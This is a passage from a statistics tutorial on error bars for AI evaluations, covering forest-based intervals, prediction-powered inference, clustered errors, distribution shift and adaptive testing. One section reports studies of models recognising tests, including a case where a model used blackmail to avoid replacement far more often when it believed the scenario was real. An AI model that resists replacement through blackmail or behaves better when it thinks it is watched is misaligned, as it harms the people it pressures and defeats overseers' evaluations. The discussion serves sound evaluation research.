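Suppose the 100 types are equally common and each estimate has a standard error of three percentage points, so each interval extends 5.9 points either way. Averaging the 100 lower ends and the 100 upper ends gives another interval of ±5.9 points. This width is right only if the estimates are always too high or too low together. If their errors were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the correct width would be ±0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of estimates, it would be ±2.7 points.

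A forest's predictions for two profiles are correlated because many of the same test results go into both. *Asymptotic Normality for Multivariate Random Forest Estimators* (Li, 2020) extends Wager and Athey's theorem to any fixed number of profiles. The predictions are then jointly normal, and their correlations go to zero as the trees get deeper, because two different profiles eventually stop sharing leaves. The proof assumes honest trees that choose each cut from a list fixed in advance, and it covers the simplest case, where cuts depend only on the features. Changing one example must also rarely change the choice of cut. Li leaves discrete features, such as six-level ratings, to future work.

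With realistic amounts of data, the correlations can be large. Li suggests a rough rule for features scaled from 0 to 1, where d is the number of features:

$$\text{correlation}\approx 1-\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}|x_j-x'_j|$$

If two tasks with 19 features differ by one level on each of two six-level scales, the rule gives a correlation of 0.98. The true correlation is probably lower, since it fell faster than the rule implies in Li's simulations with two features, but it depends heavily on how the trees choose their cuts.

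Bias is a bigger problem than correlation. Suppose the forest understates the failure risk of every type by two points. With a standard error of three points, each type's interval still covers the true risk about 90% of the time. If the errors are otherwise independent, the average over 100 types has a standard error of 0.3 points but is still two points too low, so its interval almost never covers the true average.

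### Correcting the forest's average

A tester can avoid these problems by measuring the forest's average error directly, using two random samples from the buyer's workload. For the larger sample, the tester works out only the task profiles and the forest's predictions. For the smaller one, the tester also runs the AI system and records the outcomes. Statisticians call the first sample unlabelled and the second labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine them like this:

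$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(F_i-f(X_i)\bigr)$$

Here f is the forest's predicted failure risk, the first sum runs over N unlabelled tasks and the second over m labelled ones, and F is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it succeeded. The first term is the average prediction and the second is the average error. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_e^2}{m}+\frac{s_f^2}{N}}$$

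where s_e is the standard deviation of the errors and s_f that of the predictions.

Suppose the forest predicts an average failure risk of 0.08 for 10,000 unlabelled tasks, and its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14. The tester runs 500 other tasks, and 45 fail, a rate of 0.09. The forest had also predicted an average of 0.08 for these tasks, so its mean error is 0.01. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is √(0.25²/500 + 0.14²/10,000) = 0.0113.

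| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 10,000 predictions | 0.08 | ±0.003 |
| The 500 outcomes alone | 0.09 | ±0.025 |
| Corrected average | 0.09 | ±0.022 |

The first interval is very narrow, but it is for the average prediction, which may not be close to the failure rate. The corrected interval is about 12% narrower than the one from the outcomes alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of labelled tasks that would give the same width without predictions. The effective sample size here is about 645, so using the forest saves the tester about 145 runs of the AI system.

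The corrected interval does not require the forest's predictions to be asymptotically normal. Once trained, the forest is a fixed rule that turns a task profile into a number. Its errors on the labelled tasks are therefore independent draws from one distribution, each between −1 and 1, and the ordinary central limit theorem applies to their average. Bias in the forest cancels out because it subtracts from the average error whatever it adds to the average prediction. The trees do not have to be honest, and they can use bootstrap samples or number only 100. The forest can also be trained on a different population of tasks, such as Zhou and colleagues' benchmark questions. However, both samples must be independent random draws from the target workload, and the forest must have been fitted on other data.

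### How much a forest can save

For a well-calibrated forest, the variance of the errors is the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the predictions. In the example, that is 0.082 − 0.020 = 0.062, which agrees with a standard deviation of 0.25. A forest therefore reduces the variance of the errors only to the extent that its predictions separate risky tasks from safe ones. Even if its predictions matched every task's true failure risk, errors would remain because the result of a single attempt is partly chance.

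A forest narrows the interval only slightly for very reliable systems. If failure risks average 1% across tasks, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a perfect forest would reduce the variance by only 4% and the width of the interval by 2%.

A bad forest can make the interval wider. If the predictions in the example had nothing to do with the outcomes, the corrected interval would be ±0.028, worse than ignoring the forest. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, multiplies every prediction by a weight λ to prevent this. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable choice makes it no more variable than the labelled outcomes alone. The best value is

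$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,(1+m/N)}$$

This is about 0.95 in the example and zero for the useless forest. In practice the tester has to estimate λ from the data, which adds a small error.

Most AI evaluators who use this method get their predictions from a language model judge rather than a forest. Because the judge is given the system's answer, it can often explain more of the variation in outcomes. But the tester must then run the system on all 10,000 tasks, while a forest needs only the tasks' profiles. The method seems to work with fairly few labels. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that on two public language-model benchmarks with 100 labels, nominal 90% intervals from one variant had 91% and 93% coverage.

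Using other models' results on the same questions can reduce the number of queries needed much more than using task profiles. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) combined such results with a rule for choosing informative questions and matched the precision of random sampling with up to five times fewer queries. Their method estimates accuracy on a fixed set of questions and requires earlier models' answers to them.

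The normal approximation is unreliable with all of these methods when failures are very rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% and the forest predicts exactly 0.5% for every task. In about 8% of studies, none of the 500 labelled tasks fails. Every error is then −0.005, so the corrected estimate is zero and its interval has zero width. The exact binomial upper bound from the same 500 outcomes is 0.6%.

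### Using the same tests for training and correction

A tester who has no forest yet must train one on some of the labelled tasks. Training on half of the 500 would leave 250 for the correction and widen the interval to ±0.031, even if the forest were as good as before. The tester would get a narrower interval by using all 500 outcomes without a forest.

Cross-fitting avoids this waste. The tester divides the labelled tasks into, say, ten parts and grows ten forests, each on nine of the parts. The tester then measures each forest's errors on the part left out of its training, and averages the ten forests' predictions for the unlabelled tasks. Each forest trains on 450 tasks, and all 500 contribute to the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023) show in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that the estimate is unbiased, because no task's error comes from a forest that trained on it.

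The errors are no longer fully independent, since any two forests share most of their training data. A normal interval for the cross-fitted average therefore requires algorithmic stability, meaning that forests grown on different parts of the data must make increasingly similar predictions as data accumulate. This condition is much weaker than those for an interval at a single profile, because it allows the predictions to converge to the wrong values. Zrnic and Candès tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon, using boosted trees, satellite images and between 319 and 957 plots of land with reliable labels. The method's intervals were narrower than those from data splitting or from the labels alone, and they varied less from one random split to another.

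### When some tasks are more likely to be tested

Testers often run some kinds of task more than others. Suppose half of the 10,000 tasks are routine, with a failure rate of 2%, and half are demanding, with a failure rate of 16%, so the overall rate is 9%. The forest predicts 2% for routine tasks and 14% for demanding ones, or 8% overall. Demanding tasks are expensive to run, so the tester runs 400 routine tasks and only 100 demanding ones. In this sample, the forest's predictions are correct on average for routine tasks and two points too low for demanding ones. Averaging the errors over all 500 tasks gives a correction of 0.4 points, which raises the estimate to 8.4%, still below the true 9%.

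The remedy is to weight each error by one over the probability π that the tester would run that task:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[f(X_i)+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(F_i-f(X_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

R is 1 for tasks the tester ran and 0 for the rest. The probabilities are 0.08 for routine tasks and 0.02 for demanding ones, so the correction becomes one percentage point and the estimate 9%. If the forest had been right about both groups, its average error in each would have been zero, and the estimate would have been 9% even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If a tester draws tasks at random with known probabilities, the weights are correct, so the estimate is right on average even if the forest's predictions are wrong.

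The idea comes from survey sampling and research on missing data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe their corrected average as related to methods in both fields. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the idea to AI evaluation assume that the choice of tasks does not depend on earlier results.

### Current advice on error bars

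Many evaluators don't use a random forest and only want an error bar for a benchmark score. They usually start with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen population. Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to each score, and using clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups.

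Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness in the system's answers. Running the system several times on each question reduces only the second. If the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts per question reduce the total variance by a third and four attempts by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. The standard error must be calculated from each question's average score, because treating every attempt as a new question would make the interval too narrow. Miller also advises against making a language model's answers less random just to get a smaller error bar, since this changes the behaviour being measured.

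Miller recommends comparing two systems by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

Bowyer and colleagues accept Miller's normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. If a system answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the normal interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval also starts at 84% if we assume beforehand that all success rates are equally likely. Specialised benchmarks are often small because good questions are expensive. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote, FrontierMath had about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, and some categories had fewer than three.

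They add that results from different sub-tasks are not identically distributed, so a large total number of results does not justify a normal interval, and each sub-task needs separate treatment. This is sound advice for the sub-task scores but too strict for the overall score, because the central limit theorem also holds for independent results with different success probabilities, as long as the total variance grows without bound.

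NIST's 2026 guidance adds generalized linear mixed models to the options. In a simple version, the log-odds of success depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, with similar estimates. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, which the evaluator can only partly check. The corrected average often has a wider interval, but that interval stays valid even if the forest's predictions are wrong.

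NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. A forest that relied on such labels might therefore be poor at separating risky tasks from safe ones.

### Picking out the best or worst task type

An average can hide a dangerous task type, so a tester may prefer to list all 100 estimates and report the highest. Suppose every type has a true failure risk of 8% and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of three percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 15.5% on average, just by chance. A 95% interval around 15.5% runs from 9.6% to 21.4%, which excludes the true risk. If the study were repeated many times, the highest estimate's interval would include the true risk in only about 8% of the repetitions.

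The same selection effect makes the type with the lowest estimated failure rate look safer than it is. That estimate will be about 0.5% on average, so a developer who approves the system only for that type could expect almost no failures when the actual rate is 8%. Selection exaggerates the differences between types and a forest's averaging over neighbours shrinks them, but a tester has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

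Fresh tests solve the selection problem for a single chosen type. If the developer runs 300 new tasks of the type that looked safest, about 24 will fail. An ordinary confidence interval for the success rate on these tasks is valid because the new results played no part in choosing that type.

To use the original data to make claims about all 100 types, the tester needs simultaneous coverage, where every interval contains its target in 95% of studies. With independent errors, ordinary 95% intervals achieve this in only 0.6% of studies (0.95¹⁰⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 100 intervals, so each needs 99.95% coverage and must extend 3.48 standard errors on either side of its estimate instead of 1.96. The interval for the type that looked worst would then run from about 5% to 26%.

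The correction works whatever the correlations are. If the tester knows them, Li's joint normality allows a smaller multiplier. The tester can simulate 100 normal errors with those correlations many times and find the number of standard errors that the largest one exceeds in 5% of the simulations. With no correlation, this gives 3.47, barely below the correction's multiplier, but strong correlations reduce it further. Both methods rely on the far tails of the bell curve, where the approximation is least accurate for rare failures.

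### Bands that cover every profile

Li's theorem covers a fixed list of profiles. *Asymptotic confidence bands for centered purely random forests* covers all of them at once, for simplified forests whose cuts ignore the data. The band is

$$\hat\mu(x)\pm c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\Psi(x)/n}$$

where σ̂ estimates the noise in the outcomes and Ψ depends on how much the trees' cells overlap. The multiplier c again comes from simulating the largest error, this time over the whole feature space. Unlike most limit theorems for forests, this one allows each tree to use a fixed share of the data, such as three quarters.

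In the paper's simulations, coverage was often far below 95%. The table shows the results for 95% bands with 2,000 examples and two forest designs.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Coverage with two features | Coverage with four features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60–62% | below 1% |
| 0.75 | 78–81% | 12–13% |
| 1 | 84–87% | 32–35% |
| 1.25 | 87–89% | 47–50% |

Coverage improves as the noise grows because the band gets wider while the bias stays the same. When the true function was flat, and there was therefore no bias, four features gave about the same coverage as two. For pass/fail outcomes, the standard deviation of the noise is at most 0.5, so the first row is the most relevant.

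More data can reduce coverage if the trees do not get deeper. With two features, a noise level of 1 and five rounds of cuts, coverage fell from 87% with 2,000 examples to 64% with 8,000. A sixth round raised it back to about 86%. The theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of the features, an assumption that pass/fail outcomes generally violate.

### Bounding the highest risk

The highest of the types' separate one-sided 95% upper bounds is a valid 95% upper bound on the worst type's risk, with no correction for the number of types. The worst type's own upper bound is at or above its true risk in at least 95% of studies, and the highest bound cannot be lower than that one. The same reasoning does not work for lower bounds. In the example with 100 equal types, the highest lower end of any interval was 9.6%, although no type had a risk above 8%.

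The upper bound for the worst type must be valid, which is doubtful if it comes from a forest, because forest estimates are too low where risk peaks. It is safer to define a few broad types in advance and test each one directly. Suppose a tester divides the workload into ten equally common types and runs 50 independent tasks of each, with no failures. The 500 successes give a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the average failure risk, but the bound on the riskiest type is 5.8%, because only 50 of the tests were of that type. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 tests of each type, or 2,990 in all, with no failures.

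## Correlated test items and changed conditions

Fifty tests without a failure put an upper bound of 5.8% on a task type's failure risk only if the tests are independent draws. Suppose they are ten questions about each of five documents, and the system gets each document's questions either all right or all wrong. The tester then has only five independent results, and the bound is 45%. Either bound also applies only to tasks drawn from the same pool and attempted under the same conditions. Correlated tests and changes in tasks or conditions can invalidate a bound even if the tester fixes the whole test set in advance and never reacts to a result.

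### What correlated results are worth

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. The correlation between two results from the same cluster is ρ. If every cluster has m items, the variance of the overall success rate is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions come from 63 sets, so m is about 256. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 13.7, and the questions would carry as much information as about 1,170 independent ones. The usual standard error would be 3.7 times too small, and a nominal 95% interval would cover the true rate only 40% of the time. The sets also differ in size, which raises the design effect further. Since no set has more than 500 questions, the equivalent number of independent questions for ρ = 0.05 lies between about 620 and 1,170.

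The value of 0.05 is illustrative but not extreme. It describes a system that succeeds on 70% of questions overall, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in its success rate across sets. If that standard deviation were 20 points, ρ would be 0.19 and the questions would provide about as much information as 325 independent ones.

Adding more questions from the same sets hardly helps. With ρ = 0.05, 63 sets give no more precision than 63/0.05 = 1,260 independent questions, however many questions they contain. With the same ρ, 16,000 questions spread over 1,000 sets would give the precision of about 9,100 independent questions.

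This discount applies only if the conclusions are meant to extend to new sets. If they concern only the average success rate on these 63 sets, the differences between sets add no sampling error, and the usual standard error is about right. Zhou and colleagues chose their benchmarks deliberately, so an interval for new sets has to treat the 63 as if they were a random sample.

A tester can allow for clusters without knowing ρ. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

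$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(Y_i-\bar Y)\Bigr)^2}$$

Suppose a test has ten questions on each of ten documents, and the system answers everything correctly except the ten questions on one document. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.03. The clustered formula gives 0.095, the same as for nine successes in ten independent tests.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics question in ten languages. The last two columns follow from Miller's ratios if all clusters in a test are the same size.

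| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Implied ρ | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,900 |

Miller's threefold difference comes from questions that share a passage. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such calculations, wrongly attributes it to repeated attempts at the same question. Repeated attempts also form clusters. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts at the same question have a correlation of one third. Ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions then carry as much information as 2,500 independent results, and treating all 10,000 as independent makes the standard error half as large as it should be.

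Test items can also share a template. Bowyer and colleagues show error bars for a 20-question test in which an AI agent must spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. An agent that mishandles this set-up could fail all 20 questions for the same reason. Because the test has only one template, its results can't show how much success varies between templates. Even a perfectly calculated interval therefore covers only success on this kind of puzzle, not tool use in general.

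A shared grader causes a different problem. If one language model grades every answer and always accepts a certain kind of mistake, the error affects all clusters alike, so the clustered standard error doesn't reflect it and the interval is centred on the wrong value. Using several graders and treating each one's batch as a cluster would expose their disagreements, but not a mistake they all make.

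### Clustering inside a leaf

A forest's prediction for one task profile depends on far fewer questions than the overall success rate does, and these may come from only a few sets. As Athey and colleagues showed, the prediction is a weighted average of outcomes. Let αᵢ be the weight of question i and A_c the total weight of cluster c. If the outcomes have variance σ² and the weights don't depend on them, the variance of the prediction is

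$$\sigma^2\Bigl[(1-\rho)\sum_i\alpha_i^2+\rho\sum_cA_c^2\Bigr]$$

Here ρ is the correlation that remains after accounting for the task profile. Suppose the success probability is 0.9, ρ is 0.05 and the forest weights 200 questions equally. The table shows how much the results depend on where those questions come from. The last column assumes normally distributed predictions.

| Sets supplying the 200 questions | True standard error | Coverage if the tester assumes independence |
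|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.021 | 95% |
| 40 | 0.023 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.030 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.052 | 58% |

The case in the last row is a real possibility because questions from the same set tend to have similar profiles. Most questions that demand a lot of chemistry come from a few chemistry sets, and these questions end up in a leaf with a new chemistry task.

Honesty does not protect against this kind of luck if the software assigns individual questions to the two halves of a tree's data. Suppose the system does unusually well on one set of questions, perhaps because similar material was in its training data. Questions from that set will appear in both halves. The tree then uses one half to choose a split that isolates the set, and the success rate estimated from the other half is also high.

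The usual variance estimates also don't account for correlation between questions in the same set. When the bootstrap of little bags draws random halves of the questions, each half contains about half of every set. Luck that affects a whole set therefore affects all the halves, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. The interval is too narrow for the same reason as in a plain average.

### Forests that sample whole clusters

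The R package grf handles correlated examples by drawing clusters instead of single examples. To estimate the variance, it draws half of the clusters for each small group of trees. It then draws each tree's clusters from that half, using some to place the cuts and the others to supply the outcomes. By default, it uses every example in the chosen clusters.

With 63 sets and the default settings, each group of trees gets about 31 sets, roughly 15 to place the cuts and 16 to supply the outcomes. A tree that predicts success on a law question may therefore have no law questions to average. Sampling by cluster gives a more realistic standard error, but it can also increase the bias because the forest has to rely on less similar tasks.

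The tester also has to decide whether each question or each set should count equally. In an example from the package's guide, ten clusters have one member each and an average effect of 1, and another ten have 19 members each and an average effect of 0. The overall average is 0.05 if members count equally and 0.5 if clusters do. These averages measure different things, so a valid interval for one may not contain the other.

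Clusters also matter when checking accuracy. Forest software often tests its predictions "out of bag", predicting each example using only the trees that were not trained on it. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) explains that grf uses only trees that did not draw any of the example's cluster. Otherwise a forest could look accurate because it had learned the peculiarities of a set of questions from the others in that set.

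Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, show how large the difference can be. They analysed simulated data, based on a real study, for 10,391 students in 76 schools, some of whom received a lesson about learning. When they ignored which school each student attended, the confidence interval for the lesson's average effect was about half as wide. The estimated effects for individual students had 5.8 times the variance, and there appeared to be clear differences in who benefited.

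When Athey and Wager then trained forests on four fifths of the schools, still without clustering, and tested them on the rest, the evidence for these differences almost disappeared. They concluded that the forest had mostly learned the quirks of particular schools. If the longer interval is right, an interval half as long covers the true effect only about 67% of the time.

Young and Bühlmann (2025) also use the correlations to improve the predictions themselves. In an ordinary random forest, a leaf that contains ten questions from one set and one from another gives the larger set about 91% of the weight. If ρ is 0.5, those ten questions carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, so the best weight for the larger set is about 65%. Their clustered random forest estimates such weights by weighted least squares.

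The method assumes independence between clusters, not between single examples. For a tester with 63 sets, the relevant sample size for judging whether a normal limit is plausible is therefore closer to 63 than to 16,108.

Other researchers have changed how the trees place their cuts. The usual squared error treats each result as separate evidence. Saha, Basu and Datta (2020), in *Random forests for spatially dependent data*, replace it with

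$$(Y-Z\beta)^\top Q\,(Y-Z\beta)$$

where Y lists the outcomes, Z records which leaf each example is in, and β contains the predictions for the leaves. Q is the inverse of an assumed covariance matrix. It makes the tree discount results that largely repeat one another. If the matrix describes independent results with equal variance, the method reduces to an ordinary forest.

Classification trees for pass/fail outcomes usually choose cuts by Gini impurity, a measure with no obvious version for correlated data. Saha and Datta (2023), in *Random forests for binary geospatial data*, prove that a cut reduces Gini impurity by twice as much as it reduces the average squared error. The two measures therefore lead to the same cuts, so the correction for correlated data works for pass/fail outcomes too.

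Both papers prove that their forests are consistent, meaning their estimates approach the true function as data accumulate. The 2020 paper proves the same for a version of the ordinary forest. Correlation therefore doesn't necessarily shift the centre of an interval in the long run. But consistency alone gives neither a standard error nor a coverage guarantee. The proofs also require dependence to fade with distance, as it does between distant places. Questions from one benchmark do not become less related as the benchmark grows. If the same 63 sets kept gaining questions, the forest's estimates would still depend on which sets happened to be included.

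### When the mix of tasks changes

Even perfectly independent test results can come from the wrong distribution. If p(x) is the share of test tasks with profile x and q(x) is their share in actual use, the system-level scores are

$$\text{score in testing}=\sum_xp(x)\,\mu_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad \text{score in use}=\sum_xq(x)\,\mu_{\text{use}}(x)$$

The scores can differ because the mix of profiles changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, or because the success probability at a given profile changes. A tester can often correct for covariate shift without running new tests, but not for a change in the success probability.

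The system described earlier fails on 2% of routine tasks and 16% of demanding ones. A test set of 400 routine and 100 demanding tasks gives a failure rate of about 4.8%, with an interval of ±1.9 points. If 70% of the tasks in actual use are demanding, the failure rate there is 11.8%. The interval is correct for the test set's mix of tasks, but the user wants to know the failure rate for the mix in actual use.

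Reweighting corrects this by weighting each test result by q(x)/p(x), which is 0.375 for routine tasks and 3.5 for demanding ones. The estimate becomes 11.8% on average, but the interval widens to ±5.0 points because the estimate now depends mostly on 100 results. Running 500 tasks drawn from actual use would have given an interval of ±2.8 points.

Reweighting works only where the profiles overlap. If 10% of the tasks in use have profiles that never occur in the test set, no weight can make up for the missing results. Suppose the failure rate on the other 90% is 5%. The overall failure rate could then be anything from 4.5% to 14.5%, and only an assumption about the untested profiles can narrow the range. A forest's predictions rely on an implicit assumption of this kind, because each tree places an untested profile in a leaf with the nearest tested tasks and predicts their success rate. With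 many such tasks the interval may be narrow, but it is centred on their success probability rather than that of the untested profile.

A change in the mix matters much less for a single profile with plenty of similar test results, because μ(x) does not depend on how common x is. The guide to grf likewise explains that sample weights based only on the features change what an average over many profiles estimates, but not what a prediction at a fixed profile estimates.

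The weights also have little effect on the prediction itself if each leaf covers a narrow range of feature values. Every task in a leaf then has nearly the same weight, so the weighted average is almost the same as the plain one. With 19 features, however, even a leaf with one example can span about three levels of every scale. The weights may then vary a lot within a leaf, and reweighting can shift the prediction by changing which neighbours count most.

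Young and Bühlmann find that the best weights for building a forest from correlated results depend on which tasks the predictions are for. A forest tuned for accuracy on the test set's mix of tasks may therefore be less precise than it could be on the tasks in use, even though μ(x) is the same.

### When the success probability changes

A task can have the same profile in testing and in use but a different chance of success. Users may word their requests less clearly, the system may have different tools, or a provider may update the model. A developer may also change the system because of the test results, which creates further problems. Reweighting the test results can't correct for these changes, because every result was produced under the old success probability.

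Miller gives an example in which only the temperature changes, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At the normal temperature, the model's success probabilities on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between one third and one, so its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer. It then gets every question with a success probability above 0.5 right and the others wrong, which raises its score to 75%.

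If the success probability changes after testing, the interval is centered near the old value, and collecting more data under the test conditions makes coverage of the new value worse. If the success probability in use is three percentage points lower than in testing and the standard error is two points, a 95% interval covers the new value about 68% of the time. If more tests reduce the standard error to one point, coverage falls to 15%.

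Only outcomes from actual use can reveal the change. A random sample of those outcomes can also correct the estimated failure rate, because the prediction-powered estimate described earlier remains valid however wrong the forest has become. With a failure rate of about 8%, 1,000 outcomes give a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change of three points in most cases. The estimate is an average over the workload, so updating the prediction for one profile would take new results at or near that profile.

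### Models that recognise tests

An AI system can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked language models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

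Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers put models in a fictional company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The belief may not have caused the difference, because the runs in which the model became suspicious may also have differed in other ways. The scenario was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the gap on ordinary tasks could be far smaller.

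If behaviour depends only on what the model believes, the resulting error is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of tasks that the model takes for tests. Then

$$\text{risk in use}-\text{risk in testing}=(a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{use}})\,(\text{risk if believed real}-\text{risk if believed a test})$$

With Anthropic's figures, a model that classified 60% of tests and 10% of real cases as likely tests would have a measured risk of 26% and a risk of 50% in actual use. The confidence interval around the measured risk could be very narrow, but it would be centered 24 percentage points below the risk in actual use.

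Adding a feature to the task profile that records whether a task is a test would not solve this. The feature would have one value throughout the test data and the other throughout actual use, so the two sets of tasks would not overlap. A tester can instead make the tests harder to tell from real use, which brings the two values of *a* closer together, or grade a random sample of real cases.

### Errors in the task profiles

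The theory for forest intervals takes x as given, but most of the features in Zhou and colleagues' method are GPT-4o's ratings, which are sometimes wrong. The forest therefore estimates the success probability for tasks that GPT-4o rates as having profile x, which may differ from the probability for tasks that really have that profile.

Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of tasks at level 3 of some demand and 60% of tasks at level 4, and the rater mistakes a fifth of the level-4 tasks for level 3. In a test set with 800 tasks at level 3 and 200 at level 4, the rater puts 840 tasks at level 3, and the system succeeds on 89% of them. An interval centred on 89% is slightly too low for tasks that are truly at level 3, but it is right for tasks that the rater puts at level 3, which may be enough for a user who relies on the same rater.

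The success rate for tasks rated 3 changes if the mix of tasks does. If actual use has 200 tasks at level 3 for every 800 at level 4, the rater puts 360 of every 1,000 tasks at level 3, including 160 that are really at level 4. The success rate for tasks rated 3 then falls from 89% to 77%, even though neither the system nor the rater has changed, and an interval centred on 89% is 12 points too high. Reweighting by the ratings can't correct this, because the success probability for a given rating has changed.

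Replacing the rater can have the same effect, since a newer language model may rate the same task at a different level. A tester can check for this by having both models rate the same tasks. To find errors that the two models share, people would have to rate a sample of tasks from actual use, including some that the models rated as easy.

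## Tests chosen in light of earlier results

A tester who sees a system fail a chemistry question may try more chemistry questions, or stop testing once the interval looks narrow enough. A developer may fix the failures and run the test again. These are all forms of adaptive testing, in which earlier results influence what happens next, and they violate the assumption that test results are independent draws from one distribution. The resulting problems and their remedies differ from case to case.

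| What earlier results influence | Example | Effect on μ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Which task comes next | More chemistry questions after a chemistry failure | None, if the choice uses only features in the task profile |
| When testing stops | Stop once the interval is within ±5 points | None |
| Which version of the system the developer keeps | Keep the best of 20 versions on one benchmark | Each version has its own μ(x), but luck helps decide which one the developer reports |
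| The system itself | Patch the failures and retest | μ(x) changes |

The condition in the first row is easy to violate. Suppose a system often fails questions that contain tables, and the task profile has no feature for tables. A tester who notices the pattern and tests more questions with tables might raise the failure rate among tested tasks with profile x from 10% to 30%, although the risk for a typical task with that profile is still 10%. Adversarial testing, in which people search for inputs that make a system fail, often works like this. It can show that failures exist, but the share of attempts that cause a failure depends on how people searched.

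### A study of one or two tests

Suppose a system fails half of all tasks of some type. A tester runs one test, stops if the system passes, and runs a second test if it fails. The estimated failure rate is 0 after a pass (probability 0.5), 0.5 after a failure and a pass (0.25), and 1 after two failures (0.25). The average estimate is

$$0.5\times0+0.25\times0.5+0.25\times1=0.375$$

Suppose a tester stops after a pass but runs a second test after a failure, then reports the fraction of tests that failed. Even if each test is fair, this estimate is too low on average, because a pass ends the study while a failure leads to a second test that may pass and halve the estimate. If each test independently fails with probability p, the average estimate is p(1+p)/2, so a risk of 50% looks like 37.5% and a risk of 10% looks like 5.5%. If the tester instead stops after a failure and retests after a pass,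 a risk of 50% looks like 62.5%.

Pooling many such studies of the same task type removes the bias, because total failures divided by total tests approaches the true risk. But pooling types with different risks causes another error. Suppose half the types have a failure risk of 10% and half 50%, for an average of 30%. Under the original rule, the average of the separate estimates is 21.5%, but the pooled rate is 33%, because riskier types get more tests. A forest whose leaves isolate single types makes predictions that are too low, like the separate estimates, while one whose leaves span many types gives too much weight to the riskier ones.

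Nie, Tian and colleagues prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that this kind of underestimate is common. If a rule favours options with higher averages so far, and meets a mild condition on how it chooses among the rest, the observed average for every option is, in expectation, either correct or too low. A tester hunting for failures favours task types with higher failure rates so far, and therefore tends to underestimate the failure risk of every type, because a type that happens to produce few failures early on gets few further tests to correct the estimate.

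Their smallest example has two types with failure risks μ₁ and μ₂. The tester runs one test of each, then gives the third test to the type with more failures, or to type 1 if they tie. The biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12\,\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1)$$

If both risks are 10%, the average estimate is 9.6% for type 1 and 6.0% for type 2, although the rule for breaking ties is the only difference between them.

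Choosing tests based on earlier results can bias estimates, and more data does not always remove the bias. In simulations with three options and 500 tests, Nie and colleagues found that always testing the option with the highest average so far left a lasting bias in the estimate for the best option, because testing of that option sometimes stopped after poor early results. A rule that also favoured options with few tests soon removed the bias for the best option, but not for the others.

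### Stopping when the interval looks good

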